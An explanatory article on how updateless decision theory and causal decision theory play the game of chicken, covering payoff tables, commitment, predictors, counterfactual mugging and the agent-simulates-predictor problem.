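# How updateless decision theory plays the game of chicken

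## What are chicken and updateless decision theory?

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player does best by holding firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve is the "chicken". Economists and political scientists use the game to model brinkmanship, especially between nuclear powers. Biologists call it hawk–dove and use it to model animals competing over food or territory.

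Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a rule for making decisions that Wei Dai proposed on the web forum LessWrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent (a person, or a program that makes choices) that uses UDT follows the plan that looked best before it learned anything about its situation, even when later information makes that plan look bad. Chicken is awkward for such a rule because a driver who will not react to the other has a large advantage over an opponent who does react, but crashes into one who does not.

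### The payoffs and the equilibria

In each cell of the table below, the first number is the payoff to the driver who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the other driver.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Go straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Any payoffs make the game chicken as long as winning beats a draw, a draw beats backing down, and backing down beats a crash.

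A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the other driver swerves, going straight yields 1 and swerving yields 0. If the other driver goes straight, swerving yields −1 and going straight yields −10. Each driver's best reply is therefore the opposite of what the other does, so there is one equilibrium in which the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, and another with the roles reversed. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could do better by going straight while the other swerves.

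The remaining equilibrium is mixed, meaning each driver picks at random. Suppose the other driver goes straight with probability p. Swerving has an expected payoff of −p, and going straight has one of (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. The two are equal when p = 0.1, where either choice is worth −0.1. If both drivers go straight with probability 0.1, neither has a reason to change. They both swerve 81 times in 100 and crash once in 100, and each does slightly worse on average than if both had swerved.

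The figure of 0.1 is also a threshold. A driver does better by going straight if they think the probability that the other will go straight is below 0.1, and by swerving if they think it is above 0.1. If the payoff for a crash is −c instead of −10 and the rest of the table stays the same, the threshold is 1/c by the same algebra. With a crash payoff of −1,000, a driver should therefore swerve even if the chance that the other will go straight is only 1 in 500.

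Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and the payoff table is symmetric, so it doesn't determine which of them will swerve.

### Why the first visible commitment wins

One driver can break the tie by throwing away the steering wheel. Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment* uses this example to show how a move made before the game can change the game itself. Without a wheel, the first driver can't swerve, which removes the "swerve" row from the table. The second driver now has to choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing, and so swerves, which gives the first driver +1.

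According to Collins, this works only if the commitment is observable and irreversible. If the second driver does not see the first throw out the wheel, the first has gained nothing and can no longer avoid a crash. If the first driver has a spare wheel under the seat, the second may reasonably wait for the first to use it.

Throwing away the steering wheel is part of the folklore of Cold War strategy. The New Statesman cites it, along with feigned drunkenness, as an example of how it could be rational to appear irrational. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality". In a passage of *On Escalation* that the Hudson Institute reproduces, he applied the phrase to bargaining tactics in which a party gains from acting irrationally or from the other side's expectation that it will. Kahn also compared escalation to chicken, as a reviewer in The New York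 Review of Books noted, and called it a "competition in risk-taking".

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the more careful analysis. Looking back on his early work in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he quoted his own claim that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) asks the reader to imagine a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. If two people in that culture bargain, and each knows how far the other could be pushed, the first to make a firm offer wins, since the other can only take it or leave it. Then he has them bargain by post. A letter binds its writer on signature, but the other party learns of it only on arrival, so both may sign before either letter is delivered. They are then stuck with incompatible positions, like two drivers in chicken who each remove their steering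 wheel before seeing that the other has done the same.

Schelling also infers from the postal version that a party who cannot receive messages may have the advantage if the other party knows this, because no announcement can deter the unreachable party from committing. An updateless agent is in a similar position, except that it does receive messages and has decided beforehand how much notice to take of them.

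His own driving example, given in a footnote, relies on insurance rather than damage to the car. He suggests that the winner of a dispute over right of way may be whoever first becomes fully and visibly insured against every contingency. That driver has no reason left to avoid an accident, so the other must yield, and cannot buy the same insurance because no company will now sell it. In the table, insurance that raises one driver's crash payoff above −1 makes going straight the better choice for that driver whatever the other does. A UDT driver who stands firm has neither changed the payoffs, as insurance does, nor removed an option, as tearing off the steering wheel does. The driver can still swerve and a crash still has a payoff of −10; the firmness comes from how the driver decides.

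### What causal decision theory recommends

UDT is usually contrasted with causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes how to apply CDT with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent finds the node that stands for its act, cuts every arrow leading into it, sets the node to the act under consideration, and works out the effects downstream. It repeats this for every available act and takes the one with the highest expected utility.

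In simultaneous chicken, the agent's act has no effect on the other driver's move. A CDT driver therefore estimates p, the probability that the other driver goes straight, treats it as fixed, and swerves if it is above 0.1. If the other driver has already thrown their steering wheel onto the road, p is 1 and the agent can't change it, so the agent swerves and gets a payoff of −1.

A CDT driver who can commit by throwing out the steering wheel first will do so, because that causes the other driver to swerve. CDT does badly when the chance to commit has passed or never existed. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of blackmail. A CDT agent would pay in advance for a way to bind itself against a blackmailer who can predict it, but if it is still unbound when the demand arrives, it gives in.

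Threats that would harm the person carrying them out have the same structure, and the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. Alice tells Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. He steals a little anyway. Under CDT she should let it go, since revenge would now only harm her. Yet if she were known to always carry out her threats, Bob would not have stolen, and those two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Standard game theory rules out this equilibrium by also requiring subgame perfection, which means that each player's plan must be the best one from every point in the game onwards, even points the players never reach. UDT drops this requirement. An updateless agent in Alice's place may carry out the threat, provided that people rarely steal from agents of that kind, so that it rarely has to.

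In chicken, "I will go straight even if you throw out your steering wheel" is the same kind of threat as Alice's. Subgame perfection rules it out, because a driver facing a car that can't steer does better by swerving. But if the other driver believed the threat, they would not throw out their wheel.

### How an updateless agent chooses

A policy is a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. A driver who can see whether the other car still has its steering wheel has two possible observations and two actions for each, which makes four policies: always swerve, always go straight, swerve only if the wheel is gone, and swerve only if it is still there. The agent evaluates policies using its prior, the probabilities it assigns before making any observation.

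UDT is then the rule of following the policy with the highest expected utility by the prior, whatever the agent has since observed. As a formula:

f* = argmax over f of Σ P(w) · U(w, f)

The sum runs over all possible worlds w. P(w) is the prior probability of w, and U(w, f) is the utility the agent gets in w if it follows policy f. On receiving observation x, the agent does f*(x), the action that the chosen policy f* assigns to x. The agent uses x only to look up this action, because it has already chosen the policy.

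McAllister writes the rule a little differently in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, summing over possible histories of the world whose probabilities depend on the policy. In the simpler formula, w contains everything the policy cannot influence, and U accounts for the rest.

An agent that updates first instead replaces P(w) with P(w given x), the probability of each world given what it has seen, and then picks the best action for the worlds that remain. CDT in its usual form works this way. So does evidential decision theory (EDT), which evaluates an act by how good an outcome the agent should expect if it learned that it had performed the act.

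Counterfactual mugging, one of the examples in Dai's original post, separates the two procedures. A very reliable predictor, whom the literature calls Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $10,000 if so. In Dai's version the agent begins with $100. With an infallible Omega, the final balances are these:

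| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse if asked | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The coin lands heads and Omega asks for the money. An agent that updates first gives the tails column a probability of zero, compares losing $0 with losing $100, and refuses. An updateless agent compares the averages and pays. Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect. Paying costs $50 on average and the possible reward is worth $5,000 on average, so the updateless agent pays as long as being a payer raises the chance of Omega predicting payment by more than one percentage point.

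Paying can reasonably seem strange, because the agent gives up $100 in the only world it now knows to be real for the sake of a prize in a world that did not come about. The case for paying is that most agents would have wanted to be payers if asked early enough. The LessWrong entry calls this mismatch dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent given an early chance to commit strictly prefers a different choice from the one it later makes. An EDT agent will agree to pay at any time before it learns how the coin fell, but a CDT agent will agree only before Omega has taken the copy or scan used for the prediction, because afterwards the agent's decision no longer causes anything Omega does. The entry adds that both might pay after all if they took seriously the possibility of being the simulated agent inside Omega's prediction.

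The two procedures usually agree. We can group the worlds in the sum by what the agent observes in them. If the action that f assigns to x affects only the worlds where the agent observes x, then the agent can choose the best action for each group separately, and that action is the one updating would have picked. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. An agent sees balls drawn one at a time and must state the probability that each will be red. The best policy is to name the share of red balls among those left, which is also what updating on the earlier draws would give.

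That condition fails in counterfactual mugging, because the payment on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads. Chicken is like the urn if the other driver ignores the agent. It becomes like the mugging if the other driver acts on a prediction of the agent's behavior, because a disposition to go straight can then affect which situation the agent ends up in.

### The algorithm's output in place of the physical act

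Soares and Fallenstein find two ideas in UDT. One is choosing policies, and the other concerns what an agent imagines changing when it considers an action. A CDT agent imagines a different physical act and holds fixed everything that the act doesn't causally affect. A UDT agent imagines its decision algorithm producing a different output, which changes the result wherever that algorithm runs, including inside someone else's prediction.

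They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent assigns a fixed probability p to the other's cooperating, calculates an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and defects. But because the programs are identical, they must make the same choice, so each can only get 2 or 1. A UDT agent therefore cooperates, purely to get the higher payoff for itself.

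As Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge, no one has a fully satisfactory account of how to reason about what would happen if an algorithm produced a different output from the one it does. UDT differs from its close relative functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares developed, mainly in how it handles this problem. FDT adds a node for the algorithm to the causal graph and intervenes on that node. According to a remark by Soares that the LessWrong entry quotes, Dai does not endorse the graphs and prefers to condition, as in EDT, on a probability distribution that covers logical facts as well as physical ones. The two theories usually recommend the same thing in simple versions of chicken.

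### Versions of UDT, and logical uncertainty

Dai's first version, now known as UDT 1.0, chooses a single action rather than a whole policy. On receiving observation x, it chooses the action a for which "my code outputs a on seeing x" has the highest expected utility under the prior. This is enough for counterfactual mugging, where only one observation calls for a decision. It can fail when the agent has to coordinate its action with what it would have done on seeing something else.

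In an example from the LessWrong entry, an experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. Suppose that a UDT 1.0 agent sees heads and assigns probability r to the claim that it would have said "$10" on tails, whatever it says now. Asking for $10 is then worth 10r and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − r), so the agent asks for $10 if r is above two thirds. UDT 1.1, Dai's repair from 2010, compares the four possible policies, each of which specifies an answer for heads and an answer for tails. Two of them give mismatched answers and earn nothing, one earns $10 and one earns $20, so the agent always asks for $20. The formula given earlier is UDT 1.1.

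Both versions assume that the agent can work out what each policy would lead to, but often it can't. Suppose the other driver in chicken is a short program, and the agent has a copy of its code. The program computes the trillionth decimal digit of pi, then goes straight if the digit is odd and swerves if it is even. The code and the rules of arithmetic determine what the program will do, so no further evidence about the world would help. But an agent that hasn't done the computation doesn't know whether the digit is odd or even, and should treat it as a coin toss. Swerving is then worth −0.5 on average and going straight −4.5, so the agent swerves. If it runs the program and gets an even digit, it should go straight.

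This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, such as the output of a known program. Ordinary probability theory can't represent it, because the theory assumes that anyone who knows the code also knows everything the code implies. Dai called the problem open in 2009 and, as a stopgap, assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that supplies the missing probabilities.

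UDT 2 is an attempt to address the problem. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, describes it as UDT 1.1 with two changes: policies are programs instead of lists that pair observations with actions, and the agent decides as it goes how long to think about which policy is best. The second change matters more for chicken because, as Demski points out, thinking longer is a kind of updating. An agent that computes the digit of pi before choosing a policy has updated on that digit, just as it would have updated on what it saw through the windscreen.

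An agent that settles on a policy early avoids this, but it must rely on beliefs it has barely had time to form. Demski notes that logical induction, which he regarded as the best available theory of logical uncertainty, guarantees almost nothing about the quality of beliefs after so little thought. For UDT 2 to work well, its early beliefs would at least have to reflect how poor they are, so that the agent did not commit too soon. Demski still thinks it is worth being updateless about ordinary observations. He doubts that it makes sense for the results of calculations, but he is uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

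## What does UDT do against an opponent that can predict it?

Suppose the other driver can predict what a UDT driver will do, perhaps by reading its code, and both then move at the same time. The UDT driver observes nothing before it moves, so leaving random choices aside for now, it compares two policies, going straight and swerving. Which is better depends on how the opponent uses its prediction.

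### Four opponents

A best responder predicts the UDT driver's move and then makes the move that gives itself the highest payoff, so it swerves if it predicts "straight" and goes straight if it predicts "swerve". An immovable driver, called a "madman" in some forum discussions, goes straight whatever it predicts. The table also includes an opponent that always swerves and one that copies the move it predicts. The payoffs are the UDT driver's, and every prediction is correct.

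| Opponent | If UDT goes straight | If UDT swerves | What UDT does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best responder | Opponent swerves: +1 | Opponent goes straight: −1 | Goes straight, +1 |
| Immovable driver | Opponent goes straight: −10 | Opponent goes straight: −1 | Swerves, −1 |
| Always swerves | Opponent swerves: +1 | Opponent swerves: 0 | Goes straight, +1 |
| Copies the predicted move | Opponent goes straight: −10 | Opponent swerves: 0 | Swerves, 0 |

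Against a best responder, exactly one driver swerves, and the UDT driver's policy determines which. The UDT driver goes straight, so its opponent swerves, just as it would if the UDT driver had thrown out its steering wheel.

UDT does swerve against a madman, as a commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out. The madman will drive straight whatever the agent's policy is, so the agent can only choose between crashing for −10 and swerving for −1. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that even a rock resting on the gas pedal can beat any intelligent opponent at chicken. Another objects that a rock has no preferences and so can't win anything, but UDT swerves either way, because the rock's course doesn't depend on the UDT driver's.

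The copier is like the identical program in the prisoner's dilemma. It always makes the same move as UDT, so the game can only end in a draw or a crash, and a draw is better. The copier is the only one of the four opponents against which UDT settles for a draw.

Updatelessness, the part of UDT that gives the theory its name, doesn't affect the results in this table. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates choosing a decision rule from ignoring one's observations, and argues that an agent needs both to act as it would ideally have committed to act. But ignoring observations can't change what an agent does against its twin in chicken, or in any other game where each player makes a single choice without seeing anything first, because there are no observations to ignore. UDT and CDT differ in the table only because UDT treats the opponent's prediction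 as varying with the agent's choice.

### Two beliefs that confirm themselves

A CDT driver facing the best responder still applies the 0.1 threshold to its estimate of the chance that the opponent will go straight. If its initial estimate is 0.02, it goes straight, the opponent, having predicted this, swerves, and the CDT driver gets +1. If its initial estimate is 0.9, it swerves, the opponent, having predicted this, goes straight, and the CDT driver gets −1. In both cases it was right about its opponent and made the best reply to the opponent's move. More rounds would only make it more confident, because each belief produces the evidence that supports it. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* calls chicken "a pain in the neck to analyze" by naive best-response reasoning.

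So a CDT driver doesn't always lose to a best responder. It gets whichever result it expected, and CDT gives it no reason to prefer the expectation that leads to the better result. The driver can't conclude that going straight will make the opponent swerve, because its physical act doesn't cause the prediction. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes this as a general weakness. In what it calls predictive dilemmas, one agent's way of deciding is an input to the other's, so their actions are correlated even if they decide in different ways. Players in ordinary game theory routinely model each other, and if their models are good enough, a CDT agent can't account for this.

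UDT doesn't need a starting belief about the opponent's move, because a best responder's move depends on the agent's policy. The agent gets +1 if it goes straight, since the opponent then swerves, and −1 if it swerves, since the opponent then goes straight. It therefore goes straight. FDT, as presented in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), gives the same answer.

### Could a CDT agent be the simulation?

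Some argue that CDT can be made to agree with UDT by changing only the agent's beliefs about where it is. If the opponent predicts by running a copy of the agent, the agent can't be sure it isn't the copy. And if it is the copy, its choice causes the prediction.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies how far this argument goes, beginning with Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. CDT normally recommends taking both, because the contents are fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque one holds. But suppose the agent thinks there is a one-half probability that it is the predictor's simulation.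 CDT then recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is not, an average gain of $499,500.

Chicken is less straightforward. Suppose that a best responder simulates the agent once and replies to the simulated move. The agent again gives a probability of one half to being the simulation, but now the value of each act depends on what its other instance does. The same reasoning gives these averages:

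| What the agent expects its other instance to do | Value of going straight | Value of swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | +1 | −5 |
| Swerve | −5 | −1 |

In the first row, the agent expects to go straight. If it is the simulation and swerves, the opponent goes straight, meets the real agent going straight, and they crash for −10. If it is the real agent and swerves, the opponent has already decided to swerve and the result is 0. Swerving therefore averages −5, so the agent has good reason to go straight. In the second row, the agent expects to swerve and has equally good reason to do so, since it would get −1 by swerving and −5 by going straight.

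Cooper and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if a CDT agent that expects to follow it has no incentive to deviate. They prove that when an opponent's behavior depends on sampled moves of the agent, as it does here, the best policy judged in advance is always ratifiable, though other policies may be too. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) had already proved a similar result for agents without memory. SIA, the self-indication assumption, is the rule that sets the probability of being the simulation. Taylor notes that a CDT+SIA policy need not be a UDT policy, because the agent's instances, like players with identical interests, can be stuck in a poor equilibrium where neither gains by changing alone.

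If the agent can randomize, a third policy passes the test in chicken, and it is the worst available. Let q be the probability that the agent goes straight, drawn separately in the simulation and on the road. The expected payoff is then

q² − 10q(1 − q) − (1 − q)² = 10q² − 8q − 1.

The agent's expected utility is −1 when it always swerves, falls to −2.6 at q = 0.4, and rises to +1 when it always goes straight. At q = 0.4 both acts have the same causal value, so a CDT agent that expects to follow that policy expects no gain from changing it. Cooper and colleagues find the same oddity in a prisoner's dilemma between twins, where the policy with the lowest expected utility is ratifiable.

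The simulation argument therefore helps CDT less in chicken than in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent can use it to justify doing what UDT does, but an agent that expects to swerve can also use it to justify swerving. The argument also requires the agent to identify with whatever is happening in the opponent's head. Cooper and colleagues suggest that this might be reasonable even without a literal simulation, because what an agent counts as itself should depend only on how it behaves. Someone who rejects that idea can resist the argument whenever the predictor uses a cruder method, such as looking up how similar agents behaved.

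A predictor with access to the source code might not need to sample a move, since it could read q, the UDT driver's probability of going straight, directly from the code. If the predictor best-responds, it swerves whenever q is above 0.1, the threshold from the payoff table. The UDT driver then gets q on average, because it gets 1 when it goes straight and 0 when it swerves. When q is below 0.1, the opponent goes straight and the UDT driver gets −1 − 9q on average. The best choice is still to go straight every time, so being able to randomize doesn't help.

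### How accurate the prediction must be

Perfect prediction is a strong assumption, so suppose instead that the opponent predicts correctly with probability r, whichever move the agent makes, and then plays the best reply to the move it predicted.

If the agent goes straight, the opponent swerves with probability r and crashes into it otherwise. The expected payoff is r − 10(1 − r), or 11r − 10. If the agent swerves, a correct prediction costs it 1, and a mistaken one leads both to swerve for 0, so the expected payoff is −r. Going straight is better when

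11r − 10 > −r, that is, when r > 10/12 = 5/6.

*Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) gives a general formula for two-player games in which one player acts on a fallible prediction and the other knows how reliable the prediction is. With the payoffs used here, the formula gives the same 5/6.

An opponent that is right four times in five falls below the threshold, so UDT swerves. At r = 0.9 the UDT driver goes straight, crashes in one game out of ten, and averages −0.1. Swerving would average −0.9, but going straight doesn't do better than a draw until r passes 10/11. If the predictions are no better than a coin toss, going straight averages −4.5 and swerving −0.5, the same as against the opponent that consults an unknown digit of pi.

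The worse the crash, the more accurate the opponent must be for going straight to be the better choice. With a crash payoff of −c, the opponent's accuracy r must exceed c/(c + 2). If the crash payoff is −1,000, the opponent must be wrong less than once in 501 games. The threshold can be much lower in milder games. In one that a commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant* analyzes, the payoff is 1 for backing down, whatever the opponent does, 2 for winning and 0 for a clash, so standing firm is better as soon as the opponent predicts better than chance.

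The derivation assumes that the opponent trusts its prediction, but a careful opponent might not. Suppose an opponent starts out thinking the agent is equally likely to go straight or swerve, and its predictions are right 85 percent of the time. After predicting "swerve", it should still think there is a 15 percent chance that the agent will go straight. That is above the threshold of 0.1, so it should swerve anyway. With these starting beliefs, the opponent goes straight after predicting "swerve" only if its accuracy is above 90 percent. Below that, it always swerves, so the UDT driver does best by going straight, even where the calculation above would have it swerve.

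Among people, reputation is the closest thing to this kind of prediction. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* likens modeling how someone decides to judging them by their record. On that reading, r measures how reliably a driver's reputation reaches the other driver. A fearsome reputation helps a driver little if the other driver doesn't recognize the car.

### When some opponents will not give way

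The UDT driver may also be unable to tell what kind of opponent it faces. Suppose that a share m of opponents are immovable and the rest are perfect best responders.

Going straight earns 1 against each best responder and −10 against each immovable driver, for an average of (1 − m) − 10m, or 1 − 11m. Swerving earns −1 against both, since a best responder that predicts a swerve goes straight. Going straight is better when

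1 − 11m > −1, that is, when m < 2/11, or about 18 percent.

This threshold is higher than the 0.1 at which a CDT driver starts swerving, because the two drivers value swerving differently. A CDT driver expects swerving to earn a draw whenever the opponent was going to swerve, while a UDT driver expects no draws, because a policy of swerving leads every best responder to go straight. The UDT driver therefore accepts more crashes to avoid swerving. If 15 percent of opponents are immovable, it goes straight, crashes in 15 percent of its games, and averages −0.65, which is still better than the −1 it would average by swerving and losing every game.

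Inaccurate prediction and immovable opponents both weaken the case for going straight, so together they can make UDT swerve even when neither would be enough alone. For example, if best responders predict correctly only 90 percent of the time, going straight is better only when fewer than about 8 percent of opponents are immovable.

Copiers weaken the case for going straight slightly more than immovable drivers do, because swerving against a copier earns a draw. If a share k of opponents are copiers and the rest are perfect best responders, going straight is better only when k is below 1/6. This is equivalent to the 5/6 threshold, because a best responder that mispredicts the agent makes the same move as the agent, just as a copier does.

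All these figures depend on the prior. Two UDT drivers with the same payoffs will follow opposite policies if one thinks 10 percent of opponents are immovable and the other thinks 25 percent are. If a driver could recognize immovable opponents before moving, it would do better to swerve for them and go straight against everyone else, which would average 1 − 2m. That policy is safe only if those opponents would be immovable even if UDT didn't swerve for them.

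### UDT as a bully

Demski writes that UDT has the upper hand over "updateful" agents, which take in what they learn before choosing. In games like chicken, he says, a UDT agent can be a bully or commit not to respond to bullies. An updateful agent then has to choose its best reply to a policy that won't change in response. Demski says UDT in effect decides "before" the other agent, though this refers to the order of reasoning, which needn't match the order of events.

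This depends, he says, on the usual assumption in game theory that players can find out what strategies the others have chosen. Without it, the updateful agent has nothing to respond to. The assumption corresponds to r = 1 in the calculations above, and the advantage shrinks as r falls. A UDT driver can bully only opponents that understand it, care about crashing and are willing to adjust.

Being good at prediction can therefore be a handicap. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant* says that if you play chicken with God, God loses, because you commit to not swerving and God, seeing this, has to swerve. Brams had earlier named this the paradox of omniscience. Among two-by-two games in which the players' rankings have no ties, Brams and Kilgour count six where the paradox arises, including chicken. All six have two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. They contrast these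 with games in which accurate prediction helps both sides reach a compromise, including their model of the Cuban missile crisis. In chicken the natural compromise is for both players to swerve, but a best responder that foresees its opponent swerving has no reason to swerve too.

Sources disagree about whether the omniscient player can escape the paradox. *Game theory and omniscience* argues, against Brams, that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. The commenter concluded that God would refuse to play, or would change the game or its payoffs. If staying off the road is worth 0 to both drivers, refusing makes sense for a best responder that has the option, because it would lose 1 by meeting a UDT driver who goes straight. The UDT driver then gets 0 instead of +1, but going straight is still its better policy, because a best responder that expected it to swerve would play and win.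 The handicap also applies to a UDT driver that is the better predictor of the two.

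## Why can a weaker driver beat a UDT agent that simulates it?

A UDT driver gains by going straight when a capable opponent predicts it. If the UDT driver instead has the computing power, and its opponent is an ordinary person who can't simulate it, the person can win in much the same way and needs to know only one thing about UDT.

### The number game

Soares and Fallenstein present the problem using money instead of cars. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't quite know how UDT works, but has heard that the agent is a very powerful predictor.

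The human expects the agent to foresee whatever number the human writes and choose its best response. Against a 9, the agent earns money only if it writes 1. The human therefore writes 9, and the agent foresees this and writes 1, so the human receives $9 and the agent receives $1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. They compare the human's position to a "first mover advantage", even though neither player sees the other's number before writing.

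The human stops at 9 because the plan depends on the agent having an incentive to give way. The agent can still earn a dollar by giving way to a 9, but against a 10 it gets nothing whatever it writes, so it has no incentive to write 0.

The human doesn't have to be certain that the plan will work. Suppose that if the human wrote 5, the agent would certainly write 5 too, and the human would get $5. Suppose also that if the human wrote 9 and the agent failed to foresee it, the agent would write 5 and both would get nothing. Writing 9 then earns the human more on average than writing 5, as long as the agent has more than a 5/9 chance of foreseeing it.

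It isn't clear who invented the game. Soares and Fallenstein credit a 2011 post by Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to LessWrong. A commenter in the forum thread *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* couldn't find the game in that post and believes he was the first to pose it as a difficulty for UDT. He meant it to capture something about real-world bargaining.

### From ten dollars to two moves

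*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* shrinks the game by lowering both the highest number and the permitted total to 3. This leaves two sensible choices, since a 0 earns nothing and a 3 earns something only against a 0. The payoffs for the other two numbers, own payoff first, are:

| | Other writes 1 | Other writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Write 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Write 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

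The post calls this a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. A commenter replies that in a prisoner's dilemma defecting is better whatever the other player does, whereas here the best reply to a 2 is a 1. That makes the game closer to chicken, with 2 as "straight" and 1 as "swerve". Another commenter says it isn't quite chicken, because a player who writes 1 gets a dollar whatever the other player writes, while a driver who swerves in chicken would prefer the other to swerve too.

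The stakes also differ between the number game and chicken. An agent that writes 1 in the number game still gains money, so, as one commenter says, it isn't really losing. A UDT driver that swerves against a driver going straight gets −1, which is worse than not playing if staying off the road is worth 0. Standing firm against a player who won't give way costs the agent only one dollar in the number game, but in chicken it lowers the driver's payoff from −1 to −10.

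The full number game has a compromise that chicken lacks. If both players write 5, neither can gain by changing alone, because a 6 would take the total over 10 and a 4 would earn less. If the limit is lowered from 10 to 3, two whole numbers can't split it equally, so the resulting two-move game, like chicken, has no stable draw.

### The same argument on the road

In chicken, the human decides to go straight because the UDT driver will foresee this and swerve. The UDT driver simulates the human and predicts that the human will go straight. It therefore swerves, as it would for a driver who always goes straight, and the human gets +1.

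Some commenters on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant* doubt that the human is really the weaker predictor, because the human correctly predicts what UDT will do. One concludes that an agent that can only react will naturally lose to one that can choose. The author replies that the human has no general ability to predict and knows only that the other player does. He compares this to the difference between reasoning about how a program must work and running it. That seems right, but the human needs only one correct inference about how the UDT driver will use its simulation, and can make that inference without following the simulation itself.

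The human does need to be confident that the UDT driver will run the simulation. Suppose it does so with probability s and makes its best reply to the result, and otherwise goes straight. A human who swerves then gets −1 either way. One who goes straight averages

s − 10(1 − s) = 11s − 10,

which is better than −1 when s is above 9/11, or about 82 percent. Below that, the human should swerve.

The UDT driver does worse because the human knows about the simulation. Once the human has decided to go straight, foreseeing this lets the UDT driver swerve instead of crashing, which saves it 9 points. If it could simulate opponents without anyone suspecting, doing so would never leave it worse off.

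A commenter makes a similar point about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. A responder can commit to refusing anything below $9. A proposer that foresees this can offer $9 and keep $1, while one that doesn't is likely to offer less and get nothing. But the responder has no reason to make this commitment against a proposer that can't foresee it.

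When a weaker driver beats a UDT agent that simulates it, this is Brams's paradox of omniscience, with the UDT agent as the omniscient player. The weaker driver goes straight at the UDT agent, just as a UDT agent goes straight at a best responder.

### Agent simulates predictor

Another problem, "agent simulates predictor", isolates the step that goes wrong. The AI researcher Gary Drescher distilled it from the number game, according to the commenter who claims credit for that game. It is a form of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. As before, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box.

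The agent first runs the predictor's program and learns whether the opaque box is full or empty. Either way, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.

The predictor can't run the agent's program, but it can follow the reasoning in the last paragraph. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque one empty and the agent gets $1,000. A UDT agent too slow to run the predictor, but confident that the prediction would match its choice, would have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

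More computing power doesn't always have this effect on the stronger party, and other kinds of superiority can help. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through two formal cases with an agent that decides by searching for proofs. The cases use Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, a stronger standard system for set theory, which can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true.

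In the first case, the predictor can search through all proofs in Peano arithmetic, however long, while the agent can search only ZFC proofs up to a certain length. The agent has less computing power but stronger axioms. It can quickly prove that it will take one box if and only if the predictor proves that it will, so it knows how the prediction depends on its choice without first working out the prediction. It takes one box, and the predictor, which has time to check every step the agent takes, fills the box.

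The second case swaps the two searches, giving the agent unlimited time and the predictor the stronger axioms. The agent would take both boxes whether or not the predictor had filled the box. If the box were full, the agent would find a proof that taking both yields $1,001,000. If it were empty, the agent would find no proof of anything better than $1,000. The predictor can prove this within its limit, so it leaves the box empty.

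In both cases, each party in a sense knows what the other will do, but the agent's knowledge is related to its choice in different ways. In chicken, a UDT driver would go straight if it knew only that "the human goes straight if and only if I would swerve", but it swerves if it has calculated that "the human goes straight".

One commenter on the post thinks taking both boxes in the second case might be defensible, because the agent can't prove from its own axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and so has no assurance that the prediction can be trusted. He still worries that the agent can prove it would get nothing by taking one box but can't prove that it would get $1,000,000.

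### What the calculation removes
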